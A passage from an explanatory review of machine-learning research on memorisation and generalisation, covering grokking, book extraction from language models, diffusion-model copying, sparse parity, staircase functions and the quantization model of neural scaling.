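If compression explains generalisation, a network's description should grow while it memorises and shrink when it finds the rule. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues tested this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) by compressing networks throughout training. They rounded the weights and simplified the weight matrices as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount, then measured the size of the compressed file. The rounding and simplification removed random detail left over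 from initialisation and made the files 30 to 40 times smaller than simpler methods did.

The file size rose while the networks memorised, peaked, and fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation never generalised, and their files stayed large. The compression account predicts both results. But none of the files was small enough for a description-length bound to give a useful guarantee. For addition, the file would have had to be a few thousand bits at most. The rule itself takes 72 bits, so even this careful method misses most of the simplicity of what the network has learned. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) gives such measurements a firmer theoretical basis by relating a network's description length to the volume of nearby weight settings that do about as well.

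DeMoss and colleagues conclude that the fall in complexity drives grokking. Mehendale and Chopra found evidence against this by measuring effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a weight matrix acts. A matrix of lower rank takes fewer numbers to describe. Their Transformers all memorised the training set within 250 steps, but began to generalise anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after a network reached 95% test accuracy, however late that was.

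They also forced the networks to be simple from the start, which should have made grokking happen earlier if low rank caused it. Limiting the rank of one matrix to 16, 24 or 32 never had this effect, although the final solution needed only 13 directions. Limiting the rank of the matrix that encodes the inputs stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking at all. The extra directions may help gradient descent find the rule even though the final solution doesn't need them.

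Rank is only one kind of simplicity, so this does not rule out a causal role for description length in general. The number of directions that the outputs depend on, another measure, fell while test accuracy was still rising. But the perceptrons reached 100% test accuracy while their outputs still depended on nearly all 128 directions. The drop in rank looks more like a result of learning a rule than a cause of it.

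### Rules without a shortage of room

Nanda and colleagues' network learned the rule even though it had enough capacity to store the whole table. It has about 227,000 parameters. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, it could store about 178,000 bits, twice the size of the table and almost seven times the size of the part it trained on.

Song and Ye found that Transformers can learn the rule for modular division directly even when they have enough capacity to memorise the training set. They tested many model sizes, and both the small models and somewhat larger ones with that capacity generalised without a delay.

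Their explanation is that the faster process wins. They measured how long each model took to generalise, and how long a model of the same size took to memorise an equally large set of random labels. Memorisation time depended mainly on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the labels would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\, e^{11.1 f}$$

The model needs about 3,100 epochs to memorise labels that fill half its capacity, and about 37 if they fill a tenth. As models grow, memorisation speeds up more than generalisation does, and eventually happens first. Across ten table sizes, the model size at which this happened correlated almost perfectly with the size at which grokking began, though it was typically about 48% larger.

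The comparison also gave a testable prediction. Larger tables take longer to memorise, and the fitted curves implied that no model of any size would consistently grok above a modulus of about 168. The team found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at the three other large primes they reported, 193, 197 and 199.

Limited capacity encourages a network to learn rules because it makes complete memorisation impossible when there is too much data, and slow well before that point. But limited capacity cannot be the whole cause, because many of these networks learned the rule with plenty of capacity to spare. The amount of data also matters a great deal. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) found that, across 384 configurations of a small perceptron, doubling the data made generalisation come about four times sooner, while doubling the network's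 width made it come only 1.2 times sooner.

Modular arithmetic is unusual in having one exact rule and no exceptions. Real text contains many partial rules, along with facts that follow from none of them. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on arithmetic, so the long delay before generalisation results from particular training conditions.

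### Whole books in the weights

Large language models can generalise widely and still store long texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book in small steps, gave each model 50 tokens at a time, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% for each token.

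By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised all of George Orwell's *1984* and almost all of the first Harry Potter book. The team got the model to produce a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from only its first few words. To check for false positives, they tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage in these books had a probability above one in a quadrillion.

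Yet the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the larger collection that these books came from, and most of the 200 books had less than 2% of their text in memorised passages. This fits with a tiny average capacity per token, because a model can divide its capacity very unevenly. *The Great Gatsby* takes up 2.2 million bits as plain text, less than a hundred-thousandth of what 70 billion parameters could hold at 3.6 bits each. Popular books may be stored because copies and quotations of them appear many times in the training data, making them more useful to store.

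Commercial chatbots also store long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced a 9,070-word stretch of *Harry Potter* almost exactly. Tests that require an exact match can miss such copying. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a passage that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly under the test's settings, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. It also finds more memorisation in larger models.

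### Competition and coexistence

Some experiments suggest that storing examples and learning rules compete. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes small Transformers trained on two artificial tasks, one requiring a rule and the other recall. Smaller models learned the rule, larger ones memorised, and no model did both.

Speaking a language requires both applying rules and remembering exceptions. English speakers form "jumped" from "jump" by a rule but have to remember that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a mathematical version of this problem, in which most training labels follow a single rule and the rest are random. The learner must apply the rule to new cases and remember the random labels.

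With enough spare capacity, one model can both memorise facts and learn the rule. There may still be a trade-off, because the amount of regularisation that works best for learning the rule can erase some of the facts. In experiments based on CIFAR-10, this trade-off was clear in models with fixed features but much weaker in deeper networks that learned their own features. Its strength therefore depends on the architecture and training method as well as on size.

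Memorisation can make use of a learned rule. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examines language models that memorised wrong answers in reasoning tasks. The parts of the network that computed the right answers were still active, and appeared to be a subset of the parts that produced the memorised ones. The model seems to have stored exceptions on top of the rule, much as a dictionary lists only irregular past tenses. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that language models can also generalise from facts they first learned by rote. Memorisation and generalisation seem to compete more in image generators. Farné and colleagues cite work in which these models begin to generalise only when they can no longer memorise their training images.

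## Reconstructing images

Memorisation and generalisation conflict in image generators, because a network that reconstructed its training images as well as possible could generate only copies of them. But these systems mostly produce new pictures. If reconstruction explains generalisation, something must stop the network from reconstructing its training images that well.

### Learning to remove noise

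Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The training program takes a real image x and adds random noise to every pixel:

$$y = x + \sigma z$$

Here z is a set of random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, and σ sets the amount of noise. The network f takes the noisy image y and estimates the clean image x. The loss is the squared difference between f(y) and x. This is reconstruction in the strict sense, because the target is real data.

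To generate a picture, a program starts with pure noise and runs the network on it. The first estimate is a blur, close to the average of all images, because the noise contains no information about any particular picture. The program moves the noisy image a small part of the way towards the estimate, which slightly lowers the noise level, and runs the network again. After perhaps a few hundred steps, no noise remains.

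Denoising is also tied to compression. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network's excess denoising error, added up over all noise levels, limits the KL divergence between the true distribution of images and the model's. That divergence is how much longer, on average, an image's code is when it is based on the model instead of the true distribution. A network that denoises new images almost as well as possible can therefore also compress them almost as well as possible.

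According to *dense reconstruction is the scaffold of machine learning*, engineers make denoising a dense task through the noise schedule, which sets how much noise the images receive. If a portrait has little noise, the network only has to smooth out speckles. With more noise, it has to infer the edge of a nose from the rest of the face, and with a great deal it can recover only the rough layout. Because the noise level σ can take any value, engineers can make the steps in difficulty as small as they like, and squared error gives partial credit at every level.

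Denoising tasks vary in difficulty, but networks may not learn them from easiest to hardest. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) tested whether networks learn to recover overall structure from heavy noise before they learn to recover fine detail from light noise. They tracked the loss at several noise levels during training and found no meaningful pattern.

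### A perfect denoiser can only copy

Any of the training images could in principle have produced a given noisy image, although some are much likelier than others. Squared error is lowest when the network outputs their average, weighted by those probabilities. For n training images, the perfect denoiser is therefore

$$f^*(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(y)\,x_i, \qquad w_i(y) = \frac{e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

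Suppose that each image is a single number and that the training set contains only −1 and +1. The weight on +1 is then e^(2y/σ²) times the weight on −1. The weights add up to one, so the average is

$$f^*(y) = \frac{e^{2y/\sigma^2}-1}{e^{2y/\sigma^2}+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{y}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

At y = 0.5 with σ = 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.46. With σ = 0.3, the output is 0.99997, because 0.5 is then much more likely to have come from +1 than from −1, and the formula includes no other possible original values.

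Now suppose a program starts at 0.5 and lowers the noise from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.3 and finally to 0. Halving the noise moves the value halfway to the estimate of 0.46, which gives 0.48. The denoiser then outputs 0.96, so the next step moves the value to 0.67. After that, the output is almost exactly 1, and the last step ends at 1. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as positive feedback. As the value gets closer to a training point, that point receives more weight, which moves the denoiser's output closer to it.

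If real data were spread evenly between −1 and +1, the best estimate for a noisy value of 0.5 with σ = 0.3 would be about 0.47. The perfect denoiser for the two training points outputs 1 because it assigns zero probability to all other values. More data would help, but the number of images needed to avoid such copying through data alone grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

The perfect denoiser has the lowest possible training loss, but it is in effect a table of all its training images, so its description is at least as long as theirs. A classifier can fit every training label and still do well on new photographs, as the small Inception network did with true labels. A diffusion model that completely memorises its training images, however, cannot produce new ones. Marion and Wu therefore separate novelty, which means not copying the training images, from fidelity, which means matching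 the true distribution of images. Generalisation requires both. A model that outputs pure noise, for example, is perfectly novel but has no fidelity.

### Different training sets, the same face

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested whether trained networks depend on their particular training images. They divided a collection of celebrity photographs, with duplicates removed, into separate sets of 1 to 100,000 images and trained one network on each. They started two of the networks from the same random noise and compared the faces the networks generated.

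With up to 100 training images, each network produced a near-copy of one of its own images. With 1,000, the results resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced almost the same face, which did not resemble any photograph in either set. At every noise level, their error on training images was also the same as their error on test images.

This agreement is stronger evidence of generalisation than a good test score, because the networks shared no training photographs and so must have learned something about faces in general. But two networks could also agree because they share a bias, so agreement alone does not prove that either has learned the true distribution.

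The team traced the agreement to how the networks remove noise. A network in effect breaks each noisy image into patterns, keeps the strong ones and shrinks the weak ones. The ideal version multiplies a pattern of strength s by s²/(s² + σ²). With σ = 1, a pattern of strength 3 keeps 90% of its size, and one of strength 0.5 keeps 20%. The patterns are waves that follow the contours of the image and fill its smooth regions.

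These waves suit photographs, which are mostly smooth regions with clear edges. To check that the network itself is biased towards them, the researchers also trained it on artificial images for which such waves are a poor choice. The network still used some of them and did worse than the ideal denoiser as a result. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this explanation for convolutional networks but finds that transformers do not appear to favour such waves, so the explanation may not extend to every design.

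### Mosaics of local patches

Kamb and Ganguli proposed a simpler source of new images in two properties of convolutional networks. The first is locality, which means that the network calculates each output pixel from a limited window of the input. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output, because the network applies the same calculation everywhere in the image. Locality prevents the network from comparing an entire image with its training images. Without locality, the best equivariant denoiser could still make that comparison, and it could generate only shifted copies of the training images.

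The two researchers worked out the best denoiser that obeys both restrictions. It is again a weighted average of training data, but each pixel has its own weights, which depend only on how well the patch around it matches patches from the training images. Different parts of a new image can therefore move towards patches from different training images, producing a mosaic of training patches in a new arrangement.

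For example, suppose the training set consists of one all-black image and one all-white image. The unrestricted perfect denoiser can generate only those two. A local denoiser with 3 × 3-pixel windows can generate any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

This theory predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli measured how the window size of a trained network changes with the noise level, then used their formula to calculate pictures directly from the training images. They compared each one with the picture the network produced from the same starting noise. For the best-matching network on each of four standard datasets, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match.

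The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes. When little noise remains, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one side of a shirt can develop a sleeve regardless of how many the rest has. Both the formula and the trained networks produced tops with three arms and trousers with three legs.

Larger image generators usually include attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect one another. For one such network, the local theory's median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the unrestricted perfect denoiser's 0.48. The network often seemed to turn a rough mosaic into a recognisable object. The local theory explains where the new combinations come from, but it doesn't explain how attention makes them coherent.

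Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, turned the idea into a precise condition. In their models, each pixel's estimate depends on limited information about the noisy image, such as a patch. The model memorises when

$$I(\text{clean image};\ \text{observation}) \ge \ln(\text{number of training images})$$

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much the observation reveals about the clean image. Identifying one of 50,000 images takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. If the patch reveals more than that, the denoiser can identify the training image that the patch probably came from, and copies that image. If the patch reveals less, many training images remain plausible and the denoiser averages over them. Doubling the training set raises the threshold by only one bit, so restricting the information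 is a far more efficient way to prevent copying than collecting more images.

A patch that is too small also leads to poor denoising, because it leaves out useful context. The best patch size is therefore close to the point where memorisation begins. This best size shrinks as the noise falls, because a clearer patch reveals more.

This version of the theory also applies to networks with attention and diffusion transformers, but only early in training. The r² between its predictions and the images these networks generated peaked at about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the data, then slowly declined. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out other biases from a network's design or training.

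### The time before memorisation

Even a network that can memorise its training images may produce good new images long before it does so. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

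For a network with four million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Memorisation began after about 300 steps per training image, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. Engineers who stop training between these two points get good images without copies. On these figures, the two points coincide at about 330 images, and with fewer, the network would start memorising before it could generate good faces.

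The team used every image in every training step, so that networks trained on each of their images equally often regardless of dataset size. Memorisation still took longer with more images, so the delay was not simply because networks train on each image less often when the dataset is larger.

The team attributes this to neural networks learning smooth functions faster than jagged ones. In the example with two training points, the slope of the perfect denoiser at zero is 1/σ², which is 1 for σ = 1 but 100 for σ = 0.1. With thousands of training images, the perfect denoiser has many such steep transitions. A network first learns a smooth approximation that is close to the right denoiser for real images in general, and learns the jumps between individual training images only much later. This is the reverse of grokking, in which networks memorise first and find the rule later.

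Larger networks generate good images sooner, but they also memorise sooner. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar effect of size. With 512 training images, 34% of a smaller network's outputs were new, against 17% for a larger one. With 1,024, the figures were 100% and 84%. However, all the networks trained for the same number of steps, so those with fewer images also saw each one more often.

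A model may go through a stage between copying and generalising where it does neither. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) compares diffusion models to associative memories, which store patterns and recall them from damaged versions. When such a memory becomes too full, it also produces patterns that were never stored. The paper reports similar outputs in diffusion models just as they begin to generalise, and possible examples in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

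Marion and Wu trained networks with 3 million to 201 million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10 and confirmed that the time before memorisation grows in proportion to the number of images. They conclude that it is largely settled why big diffusion models rarely memorise, since engineers stop training long before memorisation would begin. But stopping early does not explain why the images are good. In their experiments, larger models memorised sooner but also reached higher fidelity, so a simple ratio of capacity to data cannot explain both results.

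They also found that a common way to measure generalisation fails for image generators. The distance from the generated images as a group to the training images stayed nearly equal to their distance to the test images throughout training, even after the network started copying training images, because the training and test sets are so similar. The denoising loss on test images did reveal memorisation, but it was a poor guide to how good the pictures looked.

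### Do pixels teach useful features?

A network that can restore or generate a picture does not necessarily recognise what is in it. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) argues that pixel reconstruction makes a network use its capacity on the wrong details. In a photograph of 64 × 64 pixels, an animal's eye might cover 20 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. Getting the eye slightly wrong barely affects the squared error, while a small mistake in the colour of the sky can increase it much more.

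To test this, Balestriero and LeCun split small photographs into components and ranked them by how much of the variation in pixel values each explained. They then trained one classifier on only the strongest components, which explained 90% of the variation, and another on only the weakest, which explained 20%. The classifier trained on the weakest components classified 55% of test images correctly, compared with 45% for the other. Networks trained to reconstruct images learn the strongest components first and the weakest far more slowly. The conflict between reconstruction and classification was small for images without backgrounds and grew with realistic backgrounds, higher resolution and more classes.

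Two networks can also reconstruct images equally well but learn different things. Researchers trained two autoencoders on ten classes of photographs, one of them with an added classification task. Both had the same reconstruction errors on training and test images, but the one with the added task classified images with almost 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for the other. Language models with equal losses can likewise differ in ability. But the better autoencoder was also trained with labels, so the experiment doesn't show that reconstruction always leads to poor features.

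A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. To restore a missing ear, it has to use the rest of the head, whereas light noise would leave the ear visible. Balestriero and LeCun cite results in which masking raised accuracy on ImageNet from about 50% to 74%. For linear networks, they prove that adding Gaussian noise, the kind used in diffusion, does not change how useful the features are for any classification task. Masking can improve the features, but the best patch size depends on the dataset, and masking does harm on some simple datasets.

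A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a representation of the hidden part of an image, a list of numbers that describes it, instead of the pixels. One network produces a representation of the visible part, a second network produces one of the hidden part, and a predictor is trained to predict the second from the first. The representation can leave out details such as the exact position of every blade of grass, so the predictor doesn't have to use capacity on them. The training method has to prevent both networks from producing the same numbers for every image, because the predictions would then be perfect but useless.

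*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) argues that predicting representations has provable benefits. If this approach is better than reconstruction, that weakens the claim that learning works because of reconstruction. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has a dense signal, since its predictions can be partly right, but it predicts a representation rather than a piece of real data.

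### The case for generating images

Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) defend the opposite view in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* for systems that must learn from little data. An encoder turns an image into a representation, and a decoder turns a representation back into an image. Their theory assumes that an image combines separate parts, such as an animal and a background, in fairly simple ways. Engineers can build this assumption directly into a decoder, but the matching restriction on an encoder depends on the shape of the whole set of possible images, including combinations missing from the training data.

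They tested this on computer-generated scenes with two animals and a background. The training set had 11,520 images, and the test images contained new combinations of familiar animals and backgrounds, such as a penguin in a desert. An answer counted as correct only if the system identified both animals and the background.

| Training method | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
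| Encoder trained on labels | 100% | below 0.01% |
| Encoder and decoder trained to reconstruct images | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| The same, with replay | 99.9% | 83.4% |
| Less restricted decoder, with replay | 99.8% | 78.5% |

In replay, the system mixes the representations of familiar animals and backgrounds, and the decoder turns each mixture into a new image. The encoder then learns to recover each mixture from its image. This lets the system practise on a penguin in a desert even though no real image shows one.

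The advantage depends on the task and the amount of data. For new pairs of animals, which never overlapped in the images, encoders trained on labels already got at least 96% right. Replay could not produce new combinations of animal and texture, because the system stored both in the same part of its representation. Pretraining on large image collections also made encoders much better at handling new combinations without a decoder. Brady and colleagues' case is therefore about efficiency, and their evidence comes from artificial scenes much simpler than ordinary photographs.

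The 7.9% result also limits how far their work supports pixel reconstruction. That system had learned to reconstruct its training images, yet it failed on most new combinations until the decoder supplied extra examples. The main benefit came from training on generated images, which is compatible with Balestriero and LeCun's claim that reconstructing pixels is a poor way to learn features.

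## Why gradient descent needs tasks of graded difficulty

A network can generalise from a rule only if gradient descent finds that rule. Gradient descent did not find the rule for Power and colleagues' polynomial or Shaw and colleagues' algorithmic task, but neither experiment shows what went wrong. A puzzle called sparse parity does, because it is simple enough for us to calculate how much a partly correct solution reduces the loss. *dense reconstruction is the scaffold of machine learning* describes engineers as building a ladder of tasks for their models by hand, but sparse parity has no easier tasks for a model to learn first.

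### A short rule with no partial credit

Suppose each example consists of 100 random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them, say bits 4, 17 and 62. A learner sees the bits and the label but does not know which three bits matter. There are 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 possible triples, so it takes only 17.3 bits to name the right one. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so after 30 examples the true triple is almost certainly the only one left.

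A program could test every triple, but gradient descent relies on partly correct answers scoring better than wrong ones. Suppose a learner has found bits 4 and 17 but uses bit 50 in place of bit 62. When its prediction is multiplied by the true label, bits 4 and 17 cancel, because any bit times itself is 1. This leaves the product of bits 50 and 62, which is +1 half the time, so the learner does no better than chance even with two of the three bits right. Single bits and pairs do no better either. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states the general rule that the product of a set of bits has a correlation of 1 with the label if the set is exactly right and 0 otherwise.

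A theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turns this into a statement about gradients. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, give it in roughly this form. Let g be the gradient of the loss when one particular set of bits determines the label, and let ḡ be its average over all possible sets. Then

$$\text{average of } \|g-\bar g\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{F^2}{\text{number of possible sets}}$$

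where F limits the size of the model's own gradient. With 161,700 triples, the part of the gradient that depends on the right answer is typically at most F/402. If 50 of the 100 bits matter, there are about 10²⁹ possible sets, and that part shrinks to F divided by 300 trillion, far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then practically the same whichever 50 bits matter, so following it cannot lead the network to them.

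Other algorithms can learn parity easily. If the labels contain no errors, each example gives one equation about which bits matter, and Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving equations, needs only about as many examples as there are input bits. The difficulty is specific to methods that learn from averages over many examples, as gradient descent normally does. Researchers have designed networks whose structure and starting weights let them imitate other algorithms during training, but these have little in common with the networks engineers use.

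### Hidden progress on small parities

Ordinary networks learn parity when few bits matter. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. For every combination of settings, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps with at least one learning rate. The loss typically stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly.

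Several findings suggest that the flat stretch is not a blind search that eventually gets lucky. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, as some blind searches should have. The time a network took to learn depended mainly on its random starting weights and hardly at all on which examples it received. Making networks wider also sped up learning much less than running more blind searches in parallel would have.

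The team's calculation for a single neuron shows where the information comes from. If all its weights start at 1, the neuron is active whenever most of the bits are +1. The gradient for each bit's weight depends on the average of that bit times the label, taken over the examples for which the neuron is active. Multiplying the label by one of the k relevant bits cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits. When k is even, this majority vote correlates slightly more with the shorter product, so the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits.

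For four relevant bits out of about 100, this difference is around 1/1,000. The random error in an average of B examples is about 1/√B, so detecting the difference takes roughly a million examples. With ten relevant bits, it would take about 10¹⁸. A network starts with some weight on every bit instead of guessing a set, so training does push it towards the relevant bits, but the effect is tiny and does not appear in its accuracy. Barak and colleagues could see it in the weights, which moved steadily away from their starting values while the loss was still flat.

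The second premise of the dense reconstruction thesis, that today's methods can learn only from a dense signal, is therefore too strong. Gradient descent can cross a small gap between one level of difficulty and the next. But with 100 input bits, each additional relevant bit makes the search take about a hundred times more computation, so the gap soon becomes too wide to cross with any feasible amount of computing power.

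### Revealing one variable at a time

The same bits are much easier to find if the target gives credit for them separately. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term adds one bit to the previous term. They call these staircase functions. The lowest squared error a model can reach depends on which bits it uses:

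| Bits the model uses | Error on x₁x₂x₃ | Error on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3 |
| x₁ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 0 | 0 |

Finding two of the bits in the single product doesn't lower the error until the learner also finds the third. In the staircase, each new bit lowers the error by 1, so a learner that looked for one bit at a time would have to consider at most 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 candidates, compared with 161,700 triples for the single product.

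Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer network, with the same settings, separately on a product of ten out of 30 bits and on a ten-term staircase whose last term is that product. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the product alone. When they tracked the correlation between the network's output and each term of the staircase, they saw that it learned the terms from shortest to longest.

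The examples in this experiment were not sorted by difficulty. Every label was the sum of all ten terms, and the network learned the short terms first. A ladder of difficulty can work without a curriculum if the easy parts of the signal are available from the start. This helps the fourth premise of the thesis, that human writing already forms such a ladder, because pretraining presents texts in random order.

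Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied very wide two-layer networks that see each example once. Such networks can learn a function of a few hidden variables from a number of examples proportional to the number of input bits only if the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable to those in the terms before it. This condition is also sufficient, apart from rare special cases such as some symmetrical functions.

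A term can still be much longer than those before it. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ meets the condition because its last term contains no new variables, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its second term introduces two. Deleting the middle term of a three-step staircase is a small version of the proposed test that removes tasks of middle difficulty. The theorem implies that the network will then stall unless it gets disproportionately more data.

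### Supplying the intermediate steps

Engineers can also add the missing steps themselves. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, did this for parities in which half of the input bits matter. They multiplied the relevant bits in pairs, then multiplied those products in pairs, and so on until a single answer remained. They trained the model to write out all these intermediate results before the answer. During training it received the correct results of the earlier steps (teacher forcing), but in testing it had to use its own.

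Each step now involves only two numbers. With 32 input bits, the first steps require choosing among 496 pairs, whereas there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 relevant bits at once. The team proved that a simple recurrent network can learn the task with these steps in a number of updates that grows polynomially with the number of bits. Without the intermediate steps, full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates. A Transformer the size of BERT-base, an influential language model, learned nothing about the 32-bit task in more than two million training steps, but learned it easily with the intermediate results.

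Wies and colleagues extended their proof to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Such a calculation consists of a manageable number of elementary logical operations, and a network can learn it if the training data include the result of each operation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn from the final answers alone. Wies and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models added eight-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy after training on written-out calculations, compared with about 35% without them.

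Kim and Suzuki obtained a stronger result for a one-layer Transformer. With teacher forcing and enough examples, it can learn any such parity in a single gradient update. They also compared four ways of training on 64-bit inputs of which 32 bits mattered, using 100,000 examples:

- A model that trained only on the final answer learned nothing, and adding layers did not help.
- A model that generated its own intermediate steps, and trained on the errors in all of them, improved on the steps but never predicted the answer better than chance.
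- Teacher forcing solved the task.
- A model without teacher forcing also solved it when a filter blocked any step whose inputs were not yet informative. It learned the steps in stages, from the simplest to the final answer.

The model that generated its own steps failed even though its loss gave separate credit for every intermediate result. Its early mistakes fed into the later steps, and the final step could not improve until all the steps before it were right. To learn the harder steps, the model needed reliable results from the easier ones as well as credit for each step.

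These successes depend on someone knowing the solution in advance. The intermediate labels reveal which bits matter, and finding those bits was the whole difficulty of the original task. Textbooks provide similar intermediate steps when they work through a calculation, but much less help when they give only the result. Wies and colleagues used a number of sub-tasks proportional to the number of input bits, and leave open whether a few would give the same advantage. It is also unclear which real tasks resemble parity, since real data contain many accidental correlations that a model can exploit and uniformly random bits contain none.

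### Dividing text into skills

If text does contain a ladder, it ought to be possible to describe the rungs. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that predicting text divides into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. One quantum might be the ability to continue a numbered list, and another might be a fact about physics. Their model rests on three assumptions:

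1. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Networks learn the quanta in order of how much each reduces the loss.
3. The frequencies with which text calls on the quanta follow a power law, so the k-th most common one has a frequency p(k) proportional to k^−(α+1) for some positive α.

They wanted to explain scaling laws, the observation that a model's loss falls as a power of its size or of the amount of training data. Suppose that predicting each token depends on one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on the token from b to a. A model that has learned the n most common quanta still pays the extra b − a on all the others:

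$$L_n - a = (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p(k) \;\propto\; \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count, N. The avoidable loss is then proportional to N^−α.

For data, suppose that a network needs to see a quantum τ times to learn it. In D examples, the n-th quantum appears about D·p(n) times. The last one learned is the one for which this equals τ, so n^(α+1) is proportional to D/τ, and n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). Putting this into the formula for the loss gives

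$$L - a \;\propto\; D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

If α were 1, for example, the tenth quantum would be a hundredth as common as the first. Doubling the parameters would then double the number of quanta and halve the avoidable loss. Doubling the data would give only 1.4 times as many quanta and cut the avoidable loss by 29%, because each new quantum is rarer than the last and so takes more data to learn. The formula for data also applies to the number of training steps if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

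### Five hundred parities at once

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task in which they knew the quanta. They made 500 sparse parity problems, each depending on its own three bits out of the same 100. Extra input bits indicated which problem to solve. The problems' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common problem appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

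On each problem the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, as in Barak and colleagues' experiments. The drops came at different times, roughly with the most common problems first, and the loss averaged over all the problems followed a smooth curve close to a power law. A smooth fall in the overall loss can therefore be made up of hundreds of sudden drops. This is one possible explanation for why a language model's loss can fall predictably while some of its abilities appear abruptly.

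The exponents fitted the theory less well. For training steps, the theory predicted 0.29 and the measured value was 0.45. A problem ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, rather than the expected ten. The exponent for data was also higher than predicted when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect the cause was stopping training at the lowest average test loss, before the networks had learned all the problems they could. When they also counted problems learned after that point, the total grew with the amount of data about as the theory predicts.

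### Looking for quanta in language models

Real text isn't labelled with its quanta, so the team looked for quanta in a small Pythia language model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated the gradient of the loss for each one. If two predictions use the same parts of a network, their gradients should point in similar directions, so the team grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many of the 400 groups made sense. In one, the tokens were different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence.

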